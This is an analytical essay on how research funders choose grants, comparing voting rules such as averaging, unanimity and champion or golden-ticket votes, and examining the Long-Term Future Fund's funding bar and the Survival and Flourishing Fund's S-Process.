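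Frankel and colleagues found that companies put fewer novel drugs into trials where they faced more competition, and suggested that this is because rivals would also learn from the results. A charitable funder doesn't have this reason to hold back, because it benefits when anyone uses the findings. But other researchers need to hear about the findings to use them, and while drug companies must report their trials, a grantee with a disappointing result may never write it up. A committee that counts learning as part of a grant's value should therefore make sure that grantees publish their failures too.

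### Limits of the argument

The figures in the table of portfolio sizes hold only if projects succeed or fail independently. A committee that funds one field may be backing ten versions of the same idea. Suppose the idea has a 50% chance of being sound, and each project has a 10% chance of success if it is and no chance if it isn't. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, and ten grants still have an expected value of 30 units. But the chance that all ten fail rises from 60% to 67%, and it would stay above 50% however many such projects the committee funded.

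The obvious response is to back several different ideas, but related projects have an advantage for a funder that can change course. A funder learns little about the next project from ten independent failures, as the earlier calculation of hit rates showed. In this example, ten failures among related projects would cut the probability that the idea is sound to about 26%, and each further project's chance of success to about 2.6%, just below break-even. One success would prove the idea sound and double the remaining projects' original chance of success.

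Adding up the value of hits makes sense only if each one is worth as much as the last. If all the ambitious projects aim at the same problem, a second solution might add nothing. Ten ambitious grants would then be worth 60 units times the 40% chance of at least one hit, or about 24, which is still more than the 16 from ten safe grants. But each additional ambitious grant would be worth 5% less than the one before, and after thirteen, the next safe grant would be the better choice. For a $1 million fund, this is a reason to spread ambitious grants across different problems more than a reason to avoid them. Overlap matters more for a large agency, or where several funders already support work on the same problem.

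Impatient donors can make caution sensible even for a committee that cares only about the total payoff. Suppose donors give the running example's fund $1 million a year but leave permanently after a year without a hit, and their money then does no good elsewhere. Over two years, ambitious grants would have the higher expected value, 42 units against 32 for safe grants. Over three years, ambitious grants would produce about 47 units and safe grants 48, and the safe strategy's lead would grow after that. These assumptions are harsh, since donors who leave usually give their money to something else and few research results arrive within a year.

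Organizations seem to behave this way. When Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, began covering prescription drugs, it made some drug companies richer than others. Krieger and colleagues found that the companies that gained developed a larger number of novel drugs, including drugs for children, but did not develop more close copies of existing ones. The effect was strong among companies with little cash and absent among those with plenty. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors who expect money to be scarce later turn to less innovative companies. An investor can guard against a shortage by giving a startup more money at the outset, but then loses some of the freedom to stop funding it.

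A good record doesn't guarantee a fund's survival. USAID's innovation fund closed in early 2025 after the Trump administration halted foreign aid, even though its early portfolio had returned 17 times its cost. Fortune (2026) reports that two private donors have since put up $48 million to restart it as an independent nonprofit. The best protection may be a few donors who understand the odds and commit for several years.

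When a project could do harm, venture investors can gain from variance where a grant committee would not, because limited liability shields them from the damage a company does. Suppose a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of damage. A shareholder who collects the gain and bears none of the damage expects 5 units, or 10 if the stakes double to 20 units either way. A committee that counts the damage expects zero in both cases, so it gains nothing from the extra variance.

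Roberts and Weitzman's rule has the same limitation, because it assumes that a funder can always stop before a bad result arrives. That is reasonable when the bad result is a product that would lose money, but much less so for some of the risks that a commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* raises, such as dangerous experiments in virology or publicity for hazardous information. In those cases the first stage can do damage that stopping afterward does not undo, so a pilot makes the project safer to fund only if it would reveal the danger before causing it.

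## How members' judgements are combined

A committee can fund only safe projects even if every member accepts the portfolio argument. Members judge the same proposal differently, and the rule for combining their opinions may filter out ambitious proposals.

### The same scores under four rules

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) averaged its managers' scores, according to its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like*. The fund assigned each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average exceeded a threshold, which was 2.5 for the first half of 2023 and varied with the fund's income.

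A committee could instead use majority rule, which funds a proposal if more than half of the members say yes. Unanimity requires every member to say yes, so any member can veto a proposal. A champion rule funds a proposal if one member strongly backs it, whatever the others think. The table applies all four rules to invented proposals with four scores each. It counts a score above 2.5 as a yes and a score of 5 as strong backing.

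| Scores | Average above 2.5 | Majority | Unanimity | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | Reject (2.0) | Reject | Reject | Fund |
| 3, 3, 3, 2 | Fund (2.75) | Fund | Reject | Reject |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | Fund (3.0) | Reject | Reject | Fund |
| 5, 4, 3, −4 | Reject (2.0) | Fund | Reject | Fund |

The LTFF's averaging rule would have funded the proposal that everyone mildly liked and rejected the one with a single enthusiast. A champion rule would have reversed both decisions. Averaging takes account of how strongly members feel, so two enthusiasts can get a proposal funded even if their two colleagues are lukewarm. But it counts strong opposition as heavily as strong support, so one score of −4 leads to the rejection of a proposal that three of the four members would fund. A committee that talks until nobody objects is in practice following the unanimity rule, even if it never votes.

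Adding scorers makes an average more reliable, as the Norwegian data showed, but it also makes it harder for a lone supporter to get a proposal through. If one manager gives a proposal 5 and everyone else gives it 1, then at a threshold of 2.5 it passes with one other scorer and fails with two or more. With three others, the supporter would have to give more than 7 on a scale that ends at 5.

LTFF managers mostly tried to judge how likely a grant was to belong above the funding threshold, rather than estimate its expected value, and they scored clear cases less carefully. A 5 could therefore mean "obviously fund this" rather than "worth far more than a 3". When Caleb Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score, the fund warned that the ranking probably didn't represent any one manager's views very well.

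The NIH also averages scores, according to Carson and colleagues. It takes the mean score from a panel of about twenty people and funds applications in order until the money runs out, departing from that order about 5% of the time. The scientists in their experiment favored a small bonus for disagreement, which would raise the average of 5, 1, 1 and 1 from 2.0 to only about 2.3, still below a cutoff of 2.5. A champion rule would go much further than anything those scientists favored.

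A fund can also discourage lone supporters by accident. In 2013 the US National Science Foundation tried a system in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals and earned a bonus for reviewing well. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) points out that such a bonus discourages reviewers from backing a risky proposal if they expect the group to disagree. A small committee that judges its members by how often they match the final decision would have the same problem.

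### Error rates for three members

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways for an organization to choose projects. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one evaluator approves it. In a hierarchy, every level must approve it. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects than a hierarchy, but also more bad ones.

The size of the difference is easy to work out for three members who judge separately. Suppose each member says yes to 70% of the proposals that deserve funding and to 30% of those that don't. If *q* is the chance that one member says yes, the chance of approval is:

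- 1 − (1 − *q*)³ if one yes is enough
- 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ if two of the three must say yes
- *q*³ if all three must say yes

| Rule | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Approved from 20 good and 80 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes is enough | 97.3% | 65.7% | 19.5 good, 52.6 bad |
| Two of three | 78.4% | 21.6% | 15.7 good, 17.3 bad |
| All three | 34.3% | 2.7% | 6.9 good, 2.2 bad |

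A committee with unlimited money would choose its voting rule by comparing the harm of funding a bad proposal with the harm of rejecting a good one. Requiring one yes vote instead of two adds 3.8 good proposals and about 35 bad ones, so it is worthwhile only if a good grant gains more than nine times what a bad one loses. A funder that expects a few enormous successes might accept that ratio.

If a fund can afford only ten grants, the one-yes rule leaves it 72 approved proposals to choose from, and ten drawn at random from those would include about 2.7 good ones. Ten drawn from the proposals with two yeses would include 4.8. Unanimity would approve only nine, but about seven of them would be good. When money is scarce and all members judge equally well, unanimity therefore funds the most good proposals, which weakens the case for letting a single champion approve a grant.

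The result changes if members know different things. Suppose that five proposals in 100 are outstanding and that each falls within just one member's specialty. The specialist strongly backs it 70% of the time, and each colleague does so 10% of the time. Each member strongly backs an ordinary proposal 3% of the time. On average, a champion rule would then approve about 3.8 of the five outstanding proposals and 8.3 ordinary ones, and this total of about 12 is close to the number the fund can afford. Requiring two strong backers would approve fewer than one of the five on average.

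A champion rule therefore works well only if members know things their colleagues do not and rarely give strong backing. It is unclear whether experts would use the rule well, because they were more generous than others at the drug company but harsher in the study by Boudreau and colleagues.

### Champions in venture capital

Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Catching Outliers*, found that the investment committees of major venture capital firms let a single partner champion an early-stage investment. The firms said they did this to catch outliers, the rare companies that produce most of the returns. They use a more conventional majority rule for later-stage investments.

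The conditions for a champion rule are more likely to hold at an early stage. A new company may have little more than an idea and a founder, so one partner's knowledge of the technology can be worth more than three colleagues' general impressions. By the later rounds, all the partners can read the same sales figures. The investment is also larger, so a failure loses more money, and the potential return is a smaller multiple of the price, so the firm gives up less by turning down a company that succeeds.

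A grant committee could copy this sequence. In the running example, any member could approve a $20,000 pilot, and a majority would have to approve the remaining $80,000. The comparison with venture capital is limited, though, because a partner who champions a company usually works with it for years and shares in the profit or the embarrassment, while a part-time grant manager may hear little about a project after funding it.

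### Giving one person the decision

A funder can also rely on individual staff instead of a vote. Senior leaders at Coefficient Giving must formally approve grants, but they often defer to the staff who know a cause best. Experienced staff can approve some discretionary grants themselves, and one such grant took three days from proposal to approval. The funder argues that decisions requiring compromise among many people tend to be reasonable but rarely have extraordinary impact. Staff earn autonomy gradually by answering hard questions and recording forecasts that others can check.

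Regranting goes further by letting selected people, called regrantors, each spend a budget on projects they choose. Manifund, an online platform for charitable funding, started a regranting program in 2023. If the $1 million fund in the running example divided its money equally among five regrantors, each could make two grants of $100,000 without asking the others. An applicant could approach all five and need only one yes, as in a polyarchy, although the budgets would cap the number of grants. The fund would decide faster but lose the reliability that comes from pooling several opinions.

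Either arrangement makes it matter more who evaluates an application. In a question session held by the Long-Term Future Fund in December 2020, Adam Gleave, one of its managers, doubted that people do great work on their own and wanted a strong reason to fund long-term independent research. Other managers worried more about perverse incentives in universities and were readier to fund such research. If one manager's opinion decided the outcome, an independent researcher's chances would depend heavily on who received the application.

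A golden ticket is a compromise between a committee and a regrantor. The panel scores proposals as usual, but each reviewer may also guarantee funding, or top priority, for one proposal that the others would reject. CoARA's *Wildcard in the review panel* notes that this suits funders that make several awards and whose reviewers each read more than two applications. It would be hard to use with only one award. Limiting each reviewer to one ticket also keeps such strong backing rare.

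### What golden tickets have produced

The best-known example is the Danish Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment*, which funds about 50 proposals for unusual ideas in science and technology, with grants of up to 2 million kroner (roughly $300,000). Three members of a 21-person panel read each proposal without knowing who wrote it. Each panel member may cast one "decisive vote", which gives a proposal the highest priority when the foundation's board decides. Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025* describes the vote as a way to respect the uniqueness of outliers.

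With 21 votes and about 50 grants, decisive votes could settle at most 42% of a year's awards. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a review of reforms, credits golden tickets, among other methods, with reducing selection bias by countering groupthink. According to Science|Business' *US National Science Foundation looks to shake up funding* (2023), the Villum Foundation found that a sizable share of its winners would have failed under a consensus system. So the votes change which projects get funded, but that doesn't show that the new choices are better.

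Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* describes interviews with 24 recipients of Villum grants. They saw ordinary funding as conservative and controlling, and generally felt that the Villum program encouraged riskier work. The study included no unsuccessful applicants, and it cannot separate the effect of the decisive vote because the program also uses anonymous applications and explicitly asks for strange ideas.

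Wang (2026) tests the rule more directly in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, by simulating it on papers that a leading machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes each reviewer's score even for rejected papers, and many of those papers later appeared elsewhere and were cited. Wang added hypothetical places equal to 10% of the papers accepted each year, filled them from 10,625 rejected papers under different rules, and compared the results with a random draw. Wang measured each paper's outcome by its citation percentile after two years among submissions from the same year.

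| Rule for filling the extra places | Gain over a random draw, in percentile points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One reviewer far more positive than the rest | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The last rule is meant to pick the kind of paper a golden ticket is for. It takes the gap between a paper's two highest scores and subtracts the gap that its average score and number of reviewers would predict. It did no better than chance. Choosing by the highest single score, which is closer to a plain champion rule, did nearly as well as choosing by the average, but that success disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average, because papers with one very good score tend to have good averages too. In 698 pairs of papers with the same average, having one reviewer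 who thought the paper good enough to accept made almost no difference to later citations.

This seriously challenges the idea that a lone supporter usually knows something that the average score doesn't reflect. On this evidence, a committee with money for a few more grants would do best to fund the next proposals in its existing ranking. Wang cites a precedent from an NIH institute, which funded 165 grants below its usual cutoff when it received extra money in 2009. Citations per dollar for these grants were not detectably different from those for 458 grants above the cutoff.

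The test is much weaker evidence about hits. Because percentiles have a ceiling, a paper that transformed its field counts almost the same as one that was in the top 1%, and Wang acknowledges that a rule can look useless on average and still find more of the extreme successes. The papers were also finished work, whereas a champion of a proposal is backing work that nobody has done yet. No reviewer in the data used a ticket. More than 60% of the rejected papers had at least one reviewer whose score was above the estimated acceptance bar, and a reviewer allowed to rescue only one paper might choose using knowledge that the scores don't reflect. Wang also could not trace the citations of about 30% of the rejected papers.

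Some evidence on outcomes comes from ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, where program directors choose projects themselves. According to Wang, a 2024 study by Goldstein and Kearney found that directors favored proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance. These directors work full-time and follow their projects closely, so the finding may not apply to reviewers who meet once a year.

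American agencies may soon provide better data. The NSF's technology directorate began discussing golden tickets in 2022. Its head, Erwin Gianchandani, preferred to try them on research close to the market, because with basic research it could take 15 to 20 years to learn whether they had worked. He also thought reviewers might use them on projects that would have been funded anyway. COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* says that the directorate is already running a pilot. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), a September statement from the agency's acting head, says that the NSF as a whole will experiment with them. Neither document reports any results.

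The Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* suggests a related experiment: an agency would keep reviewers from seeing each other's comments and fund some of the proposals that receive both very high and very low scores. In Wang's simulation, choosing proposals by reviewer disagreement in either direction did about three percentile points better than choosing those with a lone supporter, but worse than choosing by average score.

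### One enthusiast and a harmful project

The most serious objection to champion rules is that they can let harmful projects through. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some error. If each acts whenever their own estimate is positive, the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the group takes harmful actions too often, a problem that worsens as the group grows.

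Suppose a project would do 1 unit of net damage, and each of five members estimates its value with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 1 unit. Each member has a 16% chance of thinking the project beneficial. If any one member can fund it, the chance that it gets funded is 58%. A majority rule cuts that to about 3%, and averaging the five estimates cuts it to about 1%. Limiting each member to one ticket does not solve the problem, because a single harmful grant can be enough to do the damage.

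Funders can judge a project's merits and its dangers separately. One member's approval could be enough on merit, while others could still block the project if they thought it dangerous. The LTFF already treated harm separately to some extent, since it would not fund a project that it expected to be harmful overall, however much money it had. But a veto has its own version of the curse, as Bostrom and colleagues recognized. If the same project instead did 1 unit of good and any of the five members could block it, the chance that at least one would wrongly do so would also be 58%.

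Requiring two objections works much better in this example. The committee would stop the harmful project more than 99% of the time and the beneficial one about 18% of the time. These figures assume that all five members read the proposal and make independent errors, which is a lot to expect for a $20,000 grant. A committee could reserve review by all five members for proposals in areas where damage is plausible, such as work on dangerous pathogens or on making AI systems more capable.

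### Friends and conflicts of interest

Champion rules also make favoritism easier. Suppose a member thinks a friend's proposal deserves a 2 but gives it a 5. With four scorers, this raises the average by 0.75 points, and the proposal may still fail. Under a champion rule, that one score is enough to get it funded. The risk is high in small fields, where the people qualified to judge a proposal often know its author. In the LTFF's first round of 2019, one manager recommended a grant to a researcher they had founded a company with, and disclosed the connection in the published explanation.

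The Villum Foundation deals with the problem by hiding applicants' names and choosing panel members with no connection to Danish research. It checks the proposed winners' CVs afterward, and so far no applicant has failed that check. Hiding names would not suit a fund like the LTFF, which gave great weight to who the applicant was and how well they fitted the project. Many of its grants paid for a person to learn a field, so an anonymous proposal would have left out most of what the managers needed to know.

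When proposals must carry applicants' names, a committee can let a member who knows an applicant share what they know but not score the proposal or champion it. This keeps useful information, since a former colleague may know better than anyone whether the applicant finishes projects. But in a close-knit field, the rule may prevent the person who best understands a strange idea from scoring or championing it.

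Favoritism can involve groups as well as pairs of friends. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* warns that when applicants do the reviewing, many in one subfield could agree to promote each other's proposals. An agency can check for this by comparing each reviewer's scores with the group's, but that again penalizes anyone who sincerely disagrees. The NSF now plans to try both golden tickets and more of this distributed reviewing, but the two would be hard to combine because a ticket would give each applicant a vote to trade.

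### What discussion adds

One person deciding alone may also miss mistakes that colleagues would catch. A member may know that an applicant's organization has just merged with another, or that someone tried the same experiment and failed. Asking colleagues for such facts takes little effort.

The evidence that meetings improve scores is weaker. Wang reviews a study in which two randomly formed panels judged the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. In another study, discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. That fits the finding by Carson and colleagues that scientists under a tighter budget drop projects that divide reviewers, though the downward moves could also be corrections of early enthusiasm, and nobody knows whether they were justified.

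Committee members can share facts in discussion without letting the most vocal member set the scores. Coefficient Giving's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP* describes how a core team of four considered 120 proposals that had sought NIH money. Each member first read all the abstracts and recorded their own level of interest. The team then discussed the proposals in three sessions totaling about nine hours and eliminated roughly 40%. Each of the remaining 73 went to a randomly chosen primary reviewer and usually a secondary one, who wrote separate evaluations.

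Those sessions took about four and a half minutes per proposal, or 18 minutes of staff time with all four people present. Staff time grows with the size of the group, and in the 2020 question session an LTFF manager said the fund had not added members mainly because of the work of coordinating more people. If a committee added a final round of private scores after the discussion, and let members use a ticket only then, a lone supporter could hear the objections before deciding to go ahead anyway.

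## Dividing a fixed budget

Once committee members have valued each proposal and combined their opinions, the usual rule is to rank proposals by expected value per dollar and fund them from the top down until the money runs out. The expected value per dollar of the last proposal funded is the committee's funding bar.

Suppose the $1 million fund in the running example receives four ambitious proposals worth 3.0 units each, ten safe ones worth 1.6 and ten weaker ones worth 1.0. Each costs $100,000, or one unit, so its value in units is also its value per dollar.

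| Budget | What the fund pays for | Funding bar | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 4 ambitious | 3.0 | 12.0 units |
| $1 million | 4 ambitious, 6 safe | 1.6 | 21.6 units |
| $2 million | 4 ambitious, 10 safe, 6 weaker | 1.0 | 34.0 units |

With $1 million, the average grant produces 2.16 units, but another $100,000 would pay for only one more safe proposal, worth 1.6 units. A donor choosing between this fund and another should therefore compare their bars rather than their averages. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made this point to its donors in August 2023, when Open Philanthropy was adding $2 to every $1 that others gave. Donors could count each dollar as three if they thought the $2 would otherwise have done no good, but only as one if they thought Open Philanthropy would have spent it equally well elsewhere.

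Ranking proposals by return per dollar works less well when one grant takes up a large part of the budget. If the fund has $100,000 left and the next proposal costs $200,000, the committee can skip to a cheaper proposal with a lower return per dollar, or offer half the money if half the project would be worth funding on its own.

A committee can also keep some money for next year, which makes sense if it expects its funding bar to be higher then. The LTFF evened out its spending over months but generally not over years. Its managers did not consider themselves experts on how funding would change, and they could not invest idle money as well as a large foundation. Donors had also objected to funds that held on to their money.

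### How the Long-Term Future Fund's bar moved

The LTFF's bar was a threshold for the average of its managers' scores. The bar was 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023, when it rose to 2.9 because donations had fallen while the number and quality of applications had risen.

To show donors what their money would fund, Caleb Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. Parikh and Linchuan Zhang then drew applications at random from each price band, and Zhang combined their details into fictional grants.

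| Money for six months | Threshold | A fictional grant the fund could then add |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year's work on a new way to find out how AI models reach their answers |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a blog series about the importance of this century into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist to change research topics, after an earlier training grant had produced little |
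| $10 million | lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think would have much impact |

The 2.9 threshold fell between the first two rows, so the translation was close to it. So was another example, $75,000 for a recent graduate to spend nine months working on AI safety tests with a senior researcher.

Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as someone who has recently left a leading university and wants six to twelve months' pay for research that a well-known mentor likes but the fund's managers do not find compelling. Zhang thought the median such applicant would fall a little below a bar of 2.5 and just above the old bar of 2.0.

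Funding every application that meets a given threshold also costs different amounts in different years. When the LTFF's threshold was 2.0, it never spent $7.5 million in six months because too few applications met that threshold.

### Curves instead of a ranked list

Many organizations could use either $50,000 or $1 million, and the last dollars usually do less good than the first. A ranked list ignores this because it treats each proposal as a request for one fixed amount. The S-Process (the "S" stands for simulation) takes it into account. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the process to advise funders, mostly Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn, on grants. According to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders choose four to twelve evaluators, called recommenders, who read the applications and discuss them over several meetings.

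Each evaluator draws a curve for each project showing how much the next dollar would be worth at every level of funding. The evaluator sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would not help, and how the value falls in between. Software then gives out money in small steps, each time to the project where the next dollar is worth most, until the budget runs out.

Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar for an ambitious project at 3.0 and each further dollar at less, falling in a straight line to zero at $300,000. For a safe project, the value starts at 1.6 and reaches zero at $400,000.

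| Budget | Ambitious project | Safe project | Value of the last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | 2.00 |
| $300,000 | $186,000 | $114,000 | 1.14 |
| $600,000 | $271,000 | $329,000 | 0.29 |

The funding bar is the value of the last dollar spent. When the budget is smallest, the ambitious project gets all of it, because its first dollars are worth the most. The safe project's funding catches up only as the budget grows. The arithmetic therefore doesn't require a small fund to be more cautious than a large one.

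Funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much they value each further dollar spent according to a given evaluator's advice. Each evaluator then has a share of the money, which the software spends according to that evaluator's own curves. A project therefore needs only one enthusiastic evaluator with a budget, because others who dislike it can withhold their own share but cannot cancel that support. This makes the S-Process closer to a champion rule than to averaging the evaluators' views.

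The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how unevenly evaluators can support the same project. Twelve evaluators in three groups recommended $34.33 million in grants, well above the $10 million to $20 million SFF had expected. Their recommendations included $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Three evaluators in one group accounted for $1,561,000 of that, while the six in the main group accounted for $46,000. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because once one group has met most of a project's needs, the other evaluators have less reason to add money.

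SFF also added a simulated evaluator whose curves were the average of everyone's, and used it to allocate about a tenth of the money, $3.58 million. That share included $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a safety research group. A small committee could likewise set aside part of its budget for projects that most members like and let individual members direct the rest.

The method works only if people draw curves that match their views. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by an evaluator in that year's round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves apparently did not. They implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague raised the limit for some applicants after the writer objected. Another evaluator, who thought they might be that colleague, agreed with the rest of the criticism but said the limit had made more sense in context.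 An error like this does the most harm to projects that could grow quickly if they worked.

### Splitting the bill

In 2026 Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that opens a version of the S-Process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Its users state their preferences as a funding order. For example, an evaluator might want to fund project Alpha until the next dollar would do as much good at Beta, then fund both until the next dollar would do as much good at Gamma, and so on. Funders can write an order for projects, evaluators or both.

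When two funders want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. In Habryka's example, one funder wants a project to receive up to $100,000 and another wants it to receive $150,000. If the first has a budget of $10 million and the second has $5 million, each would pay the amount shown in the table.

| Part of the grant | First funder | Second funder |
|---|---|---|
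| First $100,000 | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| Last $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $66,667 | $83,333 |

Evaluators who choose the same projects split the cost, so each can fund more of their list than they might expect. If two evaluators each have $500,000 and agree on $400,000 worth of projects, each pays $200,000 and has $300,000 left for other choices.

Without such a rule, each donor has a reason to wait. Lightcone Commons points out that a business investor wants to be first because early money buys more of the company, while a charitable donor would rather be last and let others pay. The cost-sharing rule reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the first funder in the example left the project out of its order, the second would pay the full $150,000 and the first would have $66,667 more for something else. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, admits that people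 can game the process a little, but thinks others would notice. Mowshowitz writes about AI, has been an SFF evaluator four times, and is an evaluator on the new platform.

Evaluators and funders in Lightcone Commons cannot block each other's grants. That protects unusual ideas, but it also lets a single funder pay for a project that everyone else considers dangerous. A small committee that copied the cost-sharing rule would need a separate check for harm.

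Habryka expected funders to distribute between $15 million and $25 million in the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others gave at least as much. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was expected to give about $5 million, and the LTFF put in about $2 million. Without Moskovitz, the pledges to match Tallinn's came to roughly $9 million, too little to meet the condition. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants.

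### Grants that the next round repays

Funding rounds are slow. *SFF is very suboptimal* puts SFF's wait from application deadline to decision at five months, and Lightcone Commons planned on two months for its first round. Both funders let selected people make quicker grants on their own, which the next round can repay.

On Lightcone Commons, a funder can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the budget. The project gets its money early, and the budget bears the loss if the next round's evaluators don't fund it. Funders can also repay part of a grant to a project that narrowly missed funding.

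SFF's version, called Speculation Grants, rewards good choices as well as repaying them. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025), about 40 people, known as speculators, had a combined budget of roughly $20 million, up from $4 million when the program began. SFF gives the example of Alice, who has $200,000 and grants $50,000 to the Beta Institute:

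1. Alice's budget falls to $150,000.
2. The next round's evaluators, leaving out Alice if she is one of them, compare the good done by that $50,000 with the good done by the best dollar in the round. They judge it to be worth $33,000 of those best dollars.
3. Tallinn decides how much to put back into all the speculators' budgets. If that comes to three times the total value of their grants, Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her budget rises to $249,000.

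If the evaluators had thought the grant worthless, Alice would have been left with $150,000. Either way, SFF subtracts the $50,000 from the amount the round recommends for the Beta Institute. If that amount is less than $50,000, the institute keeps the difference.

This gives grantmakers feedback within months, whereas a committee that waits for major successes may need decades. But the feedback is based on other evaluators' opinions. SFF lets speculators back a long shot that the next panel undervalues, though they will lose part of their future budget for it, even if the project succeeds ten years later.

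In 2025, SFF's speculators had paid out about $6.7 million by the time it announced the round's results. Only $0.59 million of that, about 9%, exceeded what the round's evaluators recommended. The largest excess was at the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had received $235,000 before the evaluators recommended $85,000. The agreement between speculators and evaluators is less impressive because five of the nine evaluators who made their names public were also on SFF's public list of speculators.

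### What evaluation costs

In 2026, SFF's evaluators faced about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. *SFF is very suboptimal* says each evaluator had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and rate their interest in each, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. SFF's organizers replied that evaluators had to give opinions on only 50. Even then, the suggested total of 30 hours allowed an average of at most 36 minutes per opinion. Mowshowitz has always spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time.

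If the twelve evaluators in the SFF's 2025 round spent 30 hours each, they recommended $34.33 million in 360 hours, or about $95,000 per hour. If they spent three times as long, the figure would be about $32,000. The LTFF granted about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, and its 1.5 full-time staff could work about 3,000 hours a year, which comes to about $3,000 per hour. The SFF figures leave out the hours of its staff and speculators, but those would have to number in the thousands to close the gap.

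The LTFF needed so much time because its grants were small. It funded 263 applications that year, so it spent about 11 hours per grant, including time spent on rejected applications. At an assumed cost of $100 an hour, that comes to $1,100, or about 3% of the average grant of $34,600. The work was worthwhile if it made the chosen grants more than 3% better. For a grant of $2,500, the same effort would cost almost half as much as the grant, so a committee should decide its smallest grants quickly and accept more mistakes.

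The LTFF's workload also grew much faster than its staff could have grown. *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*, by its former chair, reports that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* describes an earlier program, also mainly funded by Tallinn, with about five evaluators. That program received about 600 requests in 2023. At the LTFF's three hours per application, each evaluator would have needed nine weeks of full-time work to review them.

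Lightcone Commons charges funders a 3% platform fee and pays evaluators 2% of the money given on their advice. If the first round distributed $20 million and every funder paid the full rate, the seven evaluators Habryka named at the launch would share $400,000, an average of about $57,000 each. Lightcone Commons expects a new evaluator to spend at least 60 to 80 hours, so pay could reach $700 to $950 an hour. Evaluators who work longer or whom few funders follow will earn less per hour. Large funders also pay reduced rates, and Lightcone Commons waived all fees on the LTFF's contribution.

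A percentage fee gives evaluators a reason to prefer large grants. At 2%, an evaluator earns $200 for recommending a $10,000 grant and $20,000 for recommending a $1 million grant, though the larger one may not take much longer to check. Evaluators who care mostly about doing good may ignore this incentive, but a committee that pays its members could avoid the problem with a flat fee per proposal.

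Lightcone Commons also saves time by having its staff read each application and give it a first rating, and by letting evaluators skip subjects they don't know. Mowshowitz planned to skip such subjects because he had found it impossible to keep track of more than 200 applications at once. The first ratings could matter a great deal if busy evaluators read only the applications that staff liked. One reader of the launch announcement asked how much the staff's own views would influence where the money went.

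Habryka suggests that funders spend two or three hours if they bring their own evaluator, about ten if they need to decide which evaluators to trust, and around 50 if they choose projects directly. A donor who gives $100,000 would find it hard to justify 50 hours, which is one reason such donors use a committee.

### Whether scarce money makes funders timid

The National Science Board argued in 2007 that tight budgets push funders away from risk. When a committee averages its members' scores, this can happen even if nobody's attitude to risk changes. Suppose three LTFF managers score a proposal 4 and a fourth dislikes it. The table shows how low the fourth manager's score can go before the proposal fails.

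| Threshold | The fourth score must be above |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | −4.0 |
| 2.5 | −2.0 |
| 2.9 | −0.4 |

The proposal could pass the old threshold despite strong opposition, but mild disapproval was enough to stop it at the 2023 threshold. A proposal that all four managers scored 3 still passed. When money is scarce, proposals that divide a committee are therefore less likely to be funded, and ambitious proposals are more likely to divide one. The S-Process avoids this because one person's low opinion does not cancel another's high one, although each supporter still has less to spend when the budget is smaller.

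Little in the LTFF's fictional grants suggests that a smaller budget would have cut ambitious work most. A new approach to interpreting AI models was funded at $1 million, while the grants that needed a larger budget included translation, management training and conference travel. But Zhang wrote these grants as illustrations, and a fund's managers may not notice that they have become more cautious.

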